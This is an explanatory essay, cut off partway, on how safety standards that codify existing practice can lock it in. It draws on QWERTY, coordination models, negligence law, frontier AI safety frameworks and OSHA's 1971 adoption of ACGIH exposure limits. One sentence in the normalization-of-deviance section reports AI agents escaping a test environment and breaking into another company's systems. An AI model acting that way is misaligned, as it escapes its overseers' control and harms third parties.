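# After-the-fact safety standards and the lock-in of early AI developers' practices

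## What is an after-the-fact safety standard?

A safety standard is a published document that sets out how to make, test or run something so that it does less harm. Child car seats, industrial solvents, internet software and factory chimneys all have them. An after-the-fact standard is written once products are in use and is based largely on what their makers already do. Engineers have long written standards this way, and something similar is now happening in AI. From 2023 onwards, companies that train the most capable models published their own safety policies, and officials in Europe and lawmakers in California have since written rules that cover many of the same subjects.

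An advantage of recording what people already do is that somebody has at least tried it. But the first makers may have settled on a method because it was cheap or the first thing that worked, and once a standard contains that method, others may keep using it after a better one turns up. This is usually called lock-in, which means that a practice persists after a better one is available because people adopted or codified it first.

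### Standards, standards bodies and the law

The broadest definition of a standard comes from a teaching text by a European standards organisation, ETSI's *Understanding ICT Standardization* (2021): "a widely agreed way of doing something". The formal international definition, which Croatia's national standards institute HZN reproduces, is narrower. It covers only documents that rest on consensus, that have the approval of a recognised body, and that give rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. (Lawyers often use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for open-ended tests such as "reasonable care". The engineer's sense applies here.)

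A standards body is an organisation that agrees on and publishes such documents. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that both are private organisations in which national delegations have equal votes. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's core protocols, is looser, and anyone who joins a mailing list can take part in its work. Some standards have no standards body. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the example of CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform, which became the industry's standard for training AI models because nearly everyone used it.

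The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* distinguishes technical regulations, which companies must follow, from standards, which recognised bodies issue and companies may choose to follow. How binding a standard is in practice depends on how governments, customers and courts use it.

A standard that a law cites falls between a purely voluntary standard and a regulation. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) sets out how this works in the European Union. The European Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard in support of a particular law. Representatives of the national standards bodies decide whether to accept the request and, later, whether to adopt the text. If the finished document, known as a harmonised standard, satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the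 standard is still optional, but a company that does so usually gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities take it to meet the law until someone shows otherwise. A company that prefers its own method has to prove that the method is good enough, which is usually more work.

A standard can also gain force without legislation. A customer can write it into a contract. Mueller and Yoo note that in an American negligence case, a company's compliance with a widely accepted standard may be evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that it acted reasonably.

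### Before, alongside or after the product

Researchers commonly sort standards by when they appear. *Dimensions of Standards for Technological Innovation* (Ho and O'Sullivan, 2015) describes a scheme that the standards researcher Sherif proposed in 2001. Anticipatory standards are introduced along with a technology and define features that nobody has yet sold; Bluetooth is an example. Participatory standards develop in step with the products, as the standard for 56-kilobit modems did. Responsive standards come late and codify a product or service that has already sold with some success. Many standards mix these types. The GSM standard for mobile phones, for example, provided a platform for future growth and also incorporated market feedback.

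For most of the industrial age, standards were usually written after the fact. Standards bodies looked at the products on the market and reduced the number of variants. This changed with computing. Byrne and Golder's *The diffusion of anticipatory standards* describes how standards bodies in the late 1980s began to write standards ahead of the technology to cope with its fast growth. People who standardise early give up the chance to learn from the alternatives, and may include details that turn out not to matter. Waiting lets them learn more, but by then makers may have adopted different approaches and find it hard to agree, as happened with television transmission.

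An after-the-fact standard is close to what Sherif calls a responsive standard. Sherif places responsive standards towards the end of a technology's life, but an after-the-fact standard can come much sooner. AI models are in daily use and still improving quickly, so a standard that records present safety methods comes after the products are in use but while the technology is still young. Coming late is also not enough to make a standard after-the-fact, since a committee could wait twenty years and then demand something that no maker has ever done. A standard is after-the-fact only if most of its content comes from existing practice, which is a matter of degree.

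Incumbent practice, meaning the methods that a field's established companies already follow, is rarely uniform. A committee that sets out to record it still has to pick a reference practice to use as its model, which might be the average maker's or the best performers'. Two committees can therefore both record existing practice and require very different amounts of safety.

### From habit to obligation

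A practice typically becomes an obligation in four steps.

1. Companies act. They need some way of handling a danger, and they find one.
2. Someone describes what the companies have in common: a trade association, a researcher, a consultant, a government agency.
3. A standards body, or some other body with authority, adopts the description as a recommended or required way of working.
4. A law, a contract or a court refers to the adopted text, and ignoring it becomes expensive.

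In an invented example, three companies rent out electric scooters. Each sends a mechanic every thirty days to replace worn tyres, and since the mechanic is there anyway, he squeezes the brakes and signs a sheet. A trade association surveys its members and reports that operators inspect brakes every thirty days. A national standards body, under pressure to produce a scooter standard, writes that a mechanic shall test the brakes by hand at least once every thirty days and keep a signed record. A city then requires companies to meet the standard to get a rental licence. When a rider is hurt, the company's lawyer brings the signed sheets to court.

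The thirty-day interval was based on the tyres. Nobody tested whether brakes stay safe for that long, though everyone after the mechanics had some reason to think somebody else had. Even so, the brakes may be safe for thirty days, and a fourth company that never inspected anything now has to start.

The second step matters more than it seems, because someone describing common ground will tend to leave out practices that only the most careful company follows, and can easily leave out the reasons behind practices too.

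### Frontier developers and their frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier safety framework is the company's published policy on testing its models for severe risks and the safeguards it will apply at given levels of capability. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

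Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which describe things a model might become able to do that would call for stronger protection. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tests its models against the threshold and applies a corresponding set of safeguards if a model has crossed it. OpenAI has two tiers, requiring safeguards before release for models with "High" capability and during development for those with "Critical" capability.

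METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' safety frameworks as they stood that December. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted how many of the frameworks contained each of nine elements.

| Element | What the company sets out | Companies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
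| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and on dangerous uses | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back or withdraw a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Tests that try to bring out everything a model can do | 7 |
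| Timing of tests | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and outside oversight | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

The frameworks differ more than these counts suggest. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility, while xAI and the coding-model company Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the frameworks differ in how often companies test, how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold, and how far the safeguards go. One company may commit to deleting a dangerous model's weights, while another would only pause development. Companies also revise their frameworks, and Anthropic has since moved to version 3.0 of its policy. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found fuller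 frameworks at five leading developers, but these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clarity about who makes the decisions.

The path from practice to obligation is less straightforward here than with the scooters, because the organisation that described the practice had also helped to start it. METR proposed the idea of such a policy in 2023, before any company had one, and a year later began publishing its comparison of the resulting policies. The companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also describes the practice, and in 2025 it published reports on thresholds, capability assessments, safeguards and third-party assessment.

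### What a standard can freeze

"Freezing existing practice" can mean at least three different things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The level of safety is how much risk reduction a standard demands. In the scooter case, it is the share of failing brakes that the inspections catch before someone rides the scooter. For an AI developer, it includes how dangerous a model may become before the developer must add extra protection, and how hard that protection must be to defeat. If the level stays fixed, people keep bearing a risk that the makers could now reduce.

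The form of the procedure is the way a company must carry it out. Here, a mechanic has to test the brakes by hand and sign a sheet. Suppose an engineer invents a sensor that checks the brakes on every ride. The sensor would be safer, but a company that installed it would still have to send out the mechanic. Standards researchers distinguish performance standards, which state a result and leave the method open, from design standards, which prescribe the method. Under the WTO agreement, standards bodies should prefer performance requirements "wherever appropriate". Such requirements are hard to write for AI. A regulator can measure what a chimney emits, but Mueller and Yoo argue that the risks of AI systems are too varied for simple measures of that kind. Standards writers who cannot specify a result are likely to specify a procedure, such as a test before release or a published policy.

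A standard covers only the risks its writers thought to include. The scooter standard, for example, covers brakes but not the folding latch. In METR's comparison, most of the frameworks cover chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's does not track. Cohere's concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. The lists are still changing. In 2025 several developers added sections on manipulation, on misalignment (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) and on models that copy themselves without human help. A committee that copied the frameworks a year earlier would have included fewer of these risks in its standard.

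A committee can set or change one of these without changing the others. It can shorten the inspection interval to ten days and leave the hand test and the neglected latch unchanged, or prescribe a form and let each company choose its own level. A frozen form may even be useful, since inspectors and customers can compare companies that all report in the same way. Anyone who claims lock-in therefore needs to specify which of these has stuck, because evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

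### Why copy existing practice at all?

ISO (1976) once defined a standard as a document based on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience" and drawn up with the consensus or general approval of all the interests it affected. Relying on experience makes sense because companies that have run a procedure for years know where it fails and what it costs, while an outsider who writes requirements from first principles may demand something useless or impossible. Often nobody else has tested knowledge. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards for AI, add that small companies in particular gain from written guidance because they cannot afford specialists to work out good practice for them.

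The people whose experience informs the standard will also have to comply with it. They chose their methods under commercial pressure, and they have reason to prefer a standard they already meet. Mueller and Yoo concede that companies might drift towards whichever standards body asks least of them, but they expect the threat of regulation and public anger to limit this. That is plausible, but it depends on the public and regulators being able to tell a weak standard from a strong one.

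Frontier safety frameworks are "tested" in a weaker sense than scooter brakes. Brakes fail often enough for a scooter company to learn from its accidents, but the frameworks deal with disasters that are meant never to happen, and the oldest framework is little more than three years old. Experience can show that a company is able to carry out the procedures, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would prevent a catastrophe.

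A standard isn't necessarily harmful just because it records what companies already do. To show lock-in, one would have to show that a better practice was available and that companies kept the old one because of the standard, rather than because of cost, habit or the lack of any rule. The fair comparison is with what companies would have done without the standard, which in some industries would have been much worse.

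## Why might a practice become harder to change once it is a standard?

Economists developed the theory of lock-in in the 1980s, largely with examples from typewriters and railways. The theory is based on the idea that people often gain from doing what everyone else does, as with keyboards, but this is only partly true of safety rules.

### The typewriter keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why computers still have the letter order of a nineteenth-century typewriter. Christopher Latham Sholes arrived at something close to that order by trial and error, to stop the metal arms that carried the letters from jamming when a typist struck them in quick succession. Later machines avoided the jamming in other ways, and some had a layout called "Ideal", with ten letters in the home row that could make over 70 per cent of English words. At the start of the 1880s there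 were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and the layout could easily have disappeared, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on it.

David's explanation centres on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which typists learned on QWERTY from the beginning. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Each new user therefore made QWERTY a little more attractive to the next. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because they could change a machine's keys cheaply, while typists could not easily learn a new layout.

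David compares the process to drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back and add another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely next time. If this feedback is strong enough, one colour eventually fills nearly the whole urn. Nobody can predict at the start which colour that will be, and the early draws matter most. Economists call such a process path-dependent, meaning the outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions.

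### A better option that nobody tries

Economists say a technology has increasing returns when it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance events can then lock an economy into a technology that may not be the most efficient one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it.

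Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the subject, reproduces Arthur's numbers. In one version, some people prefer technology A by 2 points and others prefer B by 2 points, and every ten earlier adopters add 1 point to a technology's value. Once A is more than twenty adopters ahead, even the people who prefer B do better with A. Another version has a clear loser:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
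|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next adopter | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next adopter | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

Suppose people choose in turn between two options, A and B, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. A is worth 10 to the first person and B is worth 4, so the first person takes A. A is then slightly better for the next person, while B, which nobody has used, is still worth 4. Everyone takes A, and no individual makes a mistake in doing so. After ninety adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next person, but B would have been worth 31 if people had started with it. A new way of testing AI models could lose to an existing one in the same way if the new test needed years of use to become reliable and the existing test already worked passably.

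Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the theory's best-known critics, objected in 1995 that real people can plan ahead. For example, the owner of B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. Puffert replies that when a technology is new, people often can't tell which option will turn out better. A safety test may also have no owner who would profit from promoting it.

### How good is the evidence?

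The keyboard story is weaker than its fame suggests. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, which August Dvorak designed in the 1930s. David had cited a wartime US Navy experiment in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis tracked down a copy of the report, and they list the experiment's faults in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for a general audience in Reason.

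The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard and 18 on QWERTY, and reported speed gains of 75 and 28 per cent. But it compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the QWERTY group's average on the first four tests with its average on the last four. Averaging the early tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one himself. In a more careful study in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, a US government agency, ten typists needed well over 25 days of four-hour sessions to regain their old speed on the new layout. They then improved more slowly than a matched group who practised on QWERTY.

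Citing the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, Puffert estimates that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives, and he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about typing instruction. But he accepts their conclusion that switching would cost more than it gained. Similarly, a better safety method justifies changing a standard only if the improvement is worth the cost of switching, and that comparison has to include the people whom accidents would hurt.

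Laboratory evidence also supports the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes experiments from 2009 in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stuck with an inferior product and found none. This is evidence against lock-in as a general tendency of markets, but it is less relevant to practices backed by law.

British coal wagons are a better example. Puffert recounts how small, badly maintained wagons stayed on the railways until after the Second World War. The historian Scott estimated that modern wagons and matching infrastructure would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries. The mines and other businesses owned many of the wagons, and regulations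 from the previous century, which had made sense when they were written, obliged the railways to carry them at set rates or compensate the owners. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

A single flawed standard can cost less than several good ones, and railway track is an example. George Stephenson took the standard gauge, the distance between the rails, from the horse-drawn coal tramways where he had worked. Many engineers today would prefer a wider gauge, but they don't think the gain would justify converting. According to Puffert, the greater waste came from countries and companies choosing different gauges, so trains could not run from one network to another.

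### Why nobody wants to go first

Suppose all the frontier developers use the same test for dangerous capabilities. Each gets 2 points of benefit from the test's quality and 8 from using the same test as everyone else, since results are comparable and any auditor can read them. A better test would give each developer 7 points for quality. Switching to it would take away 2 points.

| | Old test | Better test, after the cost of switching |
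|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses it | 2 + 8 = 10 | 7 + 8 − 2 = 13 |
| One developer uses it alone | 2 | 7 − 2 = 5 |

Suppose a standard practice is worth 10 to each developer that follows it. A developer that switches to another practice alone gets only 5, but if all of them switch, each gets 13. Because no developer gains by switching alone, the standard can persist even though all of them would be better off switching together.

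Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner proved in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that firms will switch to a new standard if they all prefer it and know this about each other. Take two developers, A and B. If A has already switched, B gets a payoff of 2 by staying behind or 13 by following, so B follows. A can work this out in advance, and therefore switches. The same reasoning applies to a longer line of firms, working backwards from the last to the first.

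The problem arises when A is unsure what B wants. B might keep the current test because the better one suits its models badly. A gets 13 if it switches and B follows, 5 if it switches and B doesn't, and 10 if it does nothing. Switching first is therefore worthwhile only if A thinks the chance of B following is above 62.5 per cent. If each developer puts the other's chance of following at 50 per cent, neither switches, even when both would have followed willingly. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia.

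A standards body can overcome this inertia by getting the firms to state their intentions and agree on a date to switch. In Farrell and Saloner's model, such talk solves the problem when the firms' preferences coincide, but it can make inertia worse when they differ. A standards body can also create inertia if it names the old test in a standard and regulators then accept only that test, because a developer that drops the test early may lose access to a market as well as the 8 points. Committee voting rules can add delay.

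*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers users who cannot all switch at once. The first to switch bear most of the burden of incompatibility, which discourages them from switching. But new users can also rush to a new standard and strand people who still depend on the old one. An AI company with five years of results from one test has a legitimate interest in keeping those results from suddenly becoming useless.

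### Safety standards are usually minimums

The example assumes that a developer has to choose between the tests, but often it can run both. It would then keep the 8 points from sharing, gain 7 for quality and lose 2 for starting the new test, for a total of 13, minus whatever it loses by continuing the old test. As long as that loss is below 3 points, the developer gains by adding the new test even if no one else does, and it needs nobody's permission.

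Compatibility does little to explain why a level of safety would become hard to change. A factory can keep its air much cleaner than the legal exposure limit, and a maker of child car seats can exceed the required crash performance, without waiting for competitors. Compatibility does more to explain why a specific form would become hard to change, such as a prescribed test or a software protocol that two computers must share.

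A typist who learns a faster keyboard layout gets the benefit of the speed, but a company that makes a disaster less likely pays the whole cost while much of the benefit goes to strangers. A company that stays at the minimum may therefore just be saving money. But the standard itself could also discourage improvement, for four likely reasons: the burden of proof, legal protection, training, and the tendency to treat a minimum as a target.

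### The burden of proof

Before a standard exists, a person who favours inspecting brakes every thirty days and a person who favours every ten both need to give reasons. Once a committee has published a thirty-day standard, only the person who favours ten does. A presumption of conformity adds legal weight to this burden. A company that wants to use its own method may struggle to get the proof it needs because, as with Arthur's technology B, everyone follows the standard and nobody has tried the alternative for long.

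A similar shift can happen inside an organisation without any change to its written rules. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Engineers had once had to show that a flight was safe, but by the night before the launch, those who wanted to wait had to prove that it was unsafe.

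Researchers could check whether the burden of proof is making a standard harder to change by using a standards committee's minutes or a regulator's published reasons to compare the evidence that supported the original requirement with the evidence officials later demanded for a stricter one. If officials took the original figure from a survey of company practice and then rejected a lower one for lack of controlled studies, they gave existing practice an unearned advantage. Officials who would have rejected the original figure on the same grounds were just being careful.

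### Compliance as a legal shield

A company that follows a recognised standard can tell a court that it did what the experts recommended. If it tries something better and an accident happens anyway, its lawyers also have to explain why it departed from the standard. A cautious legal department could therefore prefer the old method even when the engineers prefer the new one.

American law gives companies less protection than this suggests. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932; text at Go Syfert, an online legal archive). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, each lost a coal barge in a gale while towing from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. The captains of four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of a radio forecast, but the two tugs had no proper receivers and carried on. The appeals court agreed with the trial judge that the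 lack of radios made the tugs unfit for the voyage.

The two courts disagreed about what was customary. According to Case Briefs Co's *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge had found radio use on coastal tugs almost universal, so the owner had merely fallen behind the rest of the trade. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the appeals court, thought only one company equipped its tugs and the others relied on radios their crews brought. He still held the tugs' owner responsible, because a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. Hand writes, in the extract on an Occidental College course page, that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

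*Hooper* concerned an unwritten custom and, strictly, the seaworthiness of a boat, but later courts have taken its reasoning further. In a 2013 ruling that Go Syfert lists, a federal appeals court repeated that even formal industry standards do not settle whether a company was negligent. In 1974 a Washington State court let judges find eye doctors negligent for not testing patients under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely require the test. Judges remain wary of condemning a whole industry, though, and in 1996 an appeals court warned against doing so without good reason.

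*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies this line of thinking to AI, and argues that voluntary documents such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework can already carry weight in negligence cases. Because courts ask what was reasonable and not just what was common, a developer could be found negligent even if it did what all its competitors do. On this view, a company may risk liability by ignoring a standard but still not be fully protected if it follows one.

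It is unclear how much that would worry a frontier developer. Hand had unusually good evidence, including four captains who had heard a forecast and sheltered from the same storm, and a device with a known price. Someone suing an AI company would have to show that a better safeguard existed and would have prevented the harm. Kierans and colleagues complain that developers disclose too little about their testing for outsiders to show this easily. A court can also act only after the harm has happened, which is little use if the harm is a catastrophe.

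One of their proposals could strengthen the shield. They suggest that a federal body certify developers' safety practices. They cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, as a model for encouraging companies to join. If only certified developers enjoyed such a cap, they would have a strong reason to get certified and to avoid any new method that put the certificate in doubt.

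Any defendant that complied with a standard will say so in court, so that alone shows very little about whether legal protection discourages change. Better evidence would be a memo in which lawyers or insurers advise against a safer method because it is outside the standard. Researchers could also compare places where compliance is a complete defence with places where it is only one piece of evidence. If legal protection does discourage change, companies should be slower to improve where compliance is a complete defence.

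### Auditors and staff who know the old method

Safety staff learn to run a particular test, much as David's typists learned QWERTY. Auditors learn how to check that test, and colleges build courses around it. Even if a new method is better on paper, there may be nobody qualified to approve it.

Few people have the skills to evaluate frontier AI models. Barkett and colleagues argue that people gain this expertise mainly by building the models, so it is concentrated among developers. Auditors who train at these companies, or learn from people who worked there, will probably learn to look for what the developers already look for.

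If training is the obstacle, a better method should go largely unused after approval until enough people have learned it, and adoption should be faster where someone pays for the courses. The effect should also fade with time, unless the colleges keep teaching the old method because the standard still requires it. The General Services Administration's typing study is a good model for measuring the burden of retraining. It gave a comparison group extra practice on the old keyboard, which helped separate the new keyboard's benefits from gains due to practice alone.

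### When the minimum becomes the target

A manager can treat a published minimum as a target. Suppose one scooter company inspects its brakes every ten days and another never inspects them. A thirty-day standard would force the second company to start inspecting, but it would also give the first a respectable reason to inspect less often. Whether riders are safer overall depends on how many companies of each kind there are and how much the extra inspections improved safety.

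People can also complete a procedure without thinking about the danger it is meant to prevent. Kierans and colleagues cite Juraku and Sugawara, who found that serious problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster despite formal compliance. Regulators and operators habitually overlooked knowledge that made them uncomfortable, so more paperwork of the same type would not have helped much.

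To detect this, researchers need to compare how safe companies were before and after the standard, and look for careful companies that dropped towards the minimum. A cluster of companies just above the minimum is ambiguous evidence, because most of them may have improved to reach it.

### Getting used to departures from safe practice

A weak practice can become normal before anyone writes it down, as happened before the *Challenger* accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the accident, called this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but the damage seemed more acceptable each time the shuttle returned safely. Nobody had to be reckless or dishonest, and the managers who approved the last launch believed it was safe.

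Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are vulnerable to the same thing. They point to commercial pressure, the reassurance of each release without a disaster, and safety findings that don't reach decision-makers. They also note that developers largely define and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did certification work for the US aviation regulator before the two 737 MAX crashes. AI has no mature standard for comparison, so what the industry does becomes the baseline. If a committee then wrote that baseline into a standard, a bad habit would become a requirement.

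The argument is plausible but far from proven. Barkett and colleagues chose three industries that had already had disasters, and they acknowledge that these cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. They also concede that AI companies are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. Researchers leaving a company in protest, or a company rewriting its safety policy, would be consistent with either normalization or an organisation that is learning.

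The argument also gives a reason not to wait. Normalization makes a practice gradually worse, while lock-in keeps it the same, so a written standard with a fixed level of safety could stop the decline even if that level was unimpressive when the committee chose it. NASA's managers could reinterpret the erosion partly because they were judging their own evidence. An outside body with authority to halt a launch would have made that harder.

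Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing between learning and normalization by comparing successive versions of developers' safety policies with a calendar of events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If departures are becoming normal, the wording should loosen over time, especially after a competitor's move. A researcher would also need to know what evidence the company had when it made each change, because a company can have a good reason to relax a rule that turned out to be useless.

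## What happened when US regulators adopted limits already in use?

When federal safety law for American workplaces and cars was new, around 1970, regulators in both fields began with requirements that private bodies had already written. One set limited the chemicals in factory air, and the other concerned the strength of car seats. Both stayed in force for decades despite attempts to tighten them, which makes them useful cases for testing whether copying existing practice or something else held safety back.

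### Four hundred limits at once

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the United States. The 1970 law that created it briefly allowed it to make existing standards binding without the usual public procedure. *Implications of OSHA's Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard* (Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport, 1991) describes how OSHA used this power to adopt about 400 standards, largely from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). The standards took effect in May 1971.

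An exposure limit is usually an average over an eight-hour shift. Suppose the limit for a solvent is 100 parts per million (ppm), and a worker breathes 150 ppm for two hours, 75 ppm for two hours and 50 ppm for four. The average is 81.25 ppm, so the employer has complied.

Despite its name, ACGIH is a private professional body. A committee of its members called the limits "threshold limit values" and described them as conditions under which it believed "nearly all workers may be repeatedly exposed day after day without adverse effect". The committee meant them as guidance and revised some every year, usually downwards. But once the brief chance to adopt existing limits had passed, OSHA needed a full rulemaking, with public comment and a scientific case, to change a limit or add one. In almost two decades it completed 13 such rules, covering 26 substances. By 1987 ACGIH's list had a lower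 limit than OSHA's for 234 substances and included another 168 that OSHA did not regulate.

Nobody had to search for a better practice, because the body that wrote the original limits published newer ones every year, but the law kept the 1968 version.

### Did the original limits protect health?

ACGIH also publishes a companion volume that gives the evidence for each limit. *But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) reviews the studies cited in that volume. In the 1976 edition, 225 of the 488 limits rested at least partly on human experience. Roach and Rappaport collected 80 per cent of the original studies and kept those that clearly reported how much of the substance people had breathed, how many people had breathed it and how many had suffered the effect the limit was meant to prevent. This left 158 groups of people and 70 substances. The median group had ten or eleven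 people.

Roach and Rappaport found no relationship between exposure relative to the limit and the share of people harmed. If the limits reflected health, harm should have become more common as exposure rose from well below the limit to well above it. But r², the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in another, was 0.005. The limits were more closely related to the concentrations that the supporting studies had found in workplaces and test chambers, with an r² of 0.26. A typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure in its supporting studies.

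Ten years later the list had changed a good deal, so they repeated the exercise on the 1986 edition.

| | 1976 edition | 1986 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | 158, at any exposure | 72, only at or below the limit |
| Substances | 70 | 29 |
| r² between the limit and the exposure in the studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| r² between exposure relative to the limit and the share of people harmed | 0.005 | 0.17 |
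| People affected at or below the limit | 17% | 14% |

Although the 1986 figure of 0.61 is much higher than the 1976 figure of 0.26, it is less trustworthy as evidence that the committee copied what it found in industry. To save work, Roach and Rappaport collected only the 1986 studies in which exposure was at or below the limit, and that choice can create a correlation by itself. For example, a committee could set its limits by rolling dice, giving one chemical a limit of 10 ppm and another 1,000 ppm. If researchers had studied one workplace with 5 ppm in the air and one with 500 ppm for each chemical, limits and exposures would be unrelated, with an r² of 0. Discarding workplaces above their limit would remove only the first chemical's 500 ppm workplace. Among the three that remained, a higher limit would go with a higher exposure, and r² (on a logarithmic scale) would rise to 0.25. The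 1976 analysis included exposures above the limits, so it does not have this problem.

Even the 0.26 may have a partly innocent explanation. Factories tend to take more care with more poisonous substances, so both exposures and limits would be lower for those substances even if the committee had looked only at health.

The 17 per cent figure also combines serious effects with slight ones. Among people exposed to irritants at or below the limit, 93 out of 174 noticed an effect, but for one solvent this meant that four of six volunteers found the smell too strong. Among those exposed to substances that damage health, 369 out of 2,524 were affected. A single study of 1,182 workers who handled the explosive tetryl, 50 of whom fell ill, lowers the overall share of people affected from 27 to 17 per cent.

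Some workers were harmed at exposures below the limits. Seven of 14 chemical workers exposed to a chlorinated oil at a tenth of its limit developed chloracne, a severe skin disease. The committee believed that a benzene limit of 25 ppm would prevent serious blood changes, but a study it cited had found low haemoglobin in six of 47 workers exposed to an average of 18 ppm. Roach and Rappaport compared the committee's stated aim for 28 substances with the findings of its own sources, which had already reported harm below the limit for 21 of them.

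Their explanation, which they admit is conjecture, is that the committee chose levels it thought industry could achieve. H. Stokinger, a former chairman of the committee, had written something similar in 1968. He argued that ten or twenty years of industrial experience with a chemical could yield "realistic" limits without the large safety factors that led to "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes". For those chemicals, the limits were based on the levels factories were already achieving at the time.

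### The committee's critics and defenders

Critics also objected to the influence of the committee's advisers. In a 1988 article on corporate influence, Castleman and Ziem reported that 104 of the limits rested on unpublished claims, often from industry scientists whose employers had a financial interest in the substance. Robinson and colleagues repeat some of their examples: Dow Chemical representatives who served as consultants to the committee influenced the limits for three chemicals, and DuPont's representatives were largely responsible for two others. Another former chairman replied to the article and partly supported it, hinting at "chicanery" among industry consultants.

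None of this proves that a particular limit was wrong. Companies often had the only measurements of their own workplaces, and a committee that refused to talk to them would have known less. But when the data are unpublished, nobody else can check whether the company left out unfavorable results.

Roach and Rappaport quote several replies from ACGIH's defenders. Stokinger maintained in 1988 that there had been no case of serious harm in more than 40 years where employers kept to the limits. Mastromatteo, the committee's chairman at the time, called the limits health-based recommendations drawn from published studies, and acknowledged that they might not protect unusually susceptible workers. In its booklet, ACGIH also advised employers to keep all contaminants as low as practical.

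Roach and Rappaport pointed out that the limit for benzene had fallen from 100 ppm in the 1940s to 10 ppm, and the one for vinyl chloride from 500 ppm to 5 ppm. The earlier limits are unlikely to have protected nearly all workers. Stokinger's clean record is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the published surveys behind the whole list covered fewer than 10,000 employees. The limits are easier to defend as advice. A committee should lower its figures as it learns more, and an employer who followed the newest list and the booklet would have been reasonably cautious. The advice became much less useful once OSHA made one year's edition law.

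### The 1989 update and the 1992 ruling

In 1987 OSHA's director, John Pendergrass, decided to update the limits. The agency had made little progress regulating one substance at a time, so it chose to revise the whole table in one rule. It again started from ACGIH's list, this time the 1987–88 edition, and argued that no other list was readily available for the purpose.

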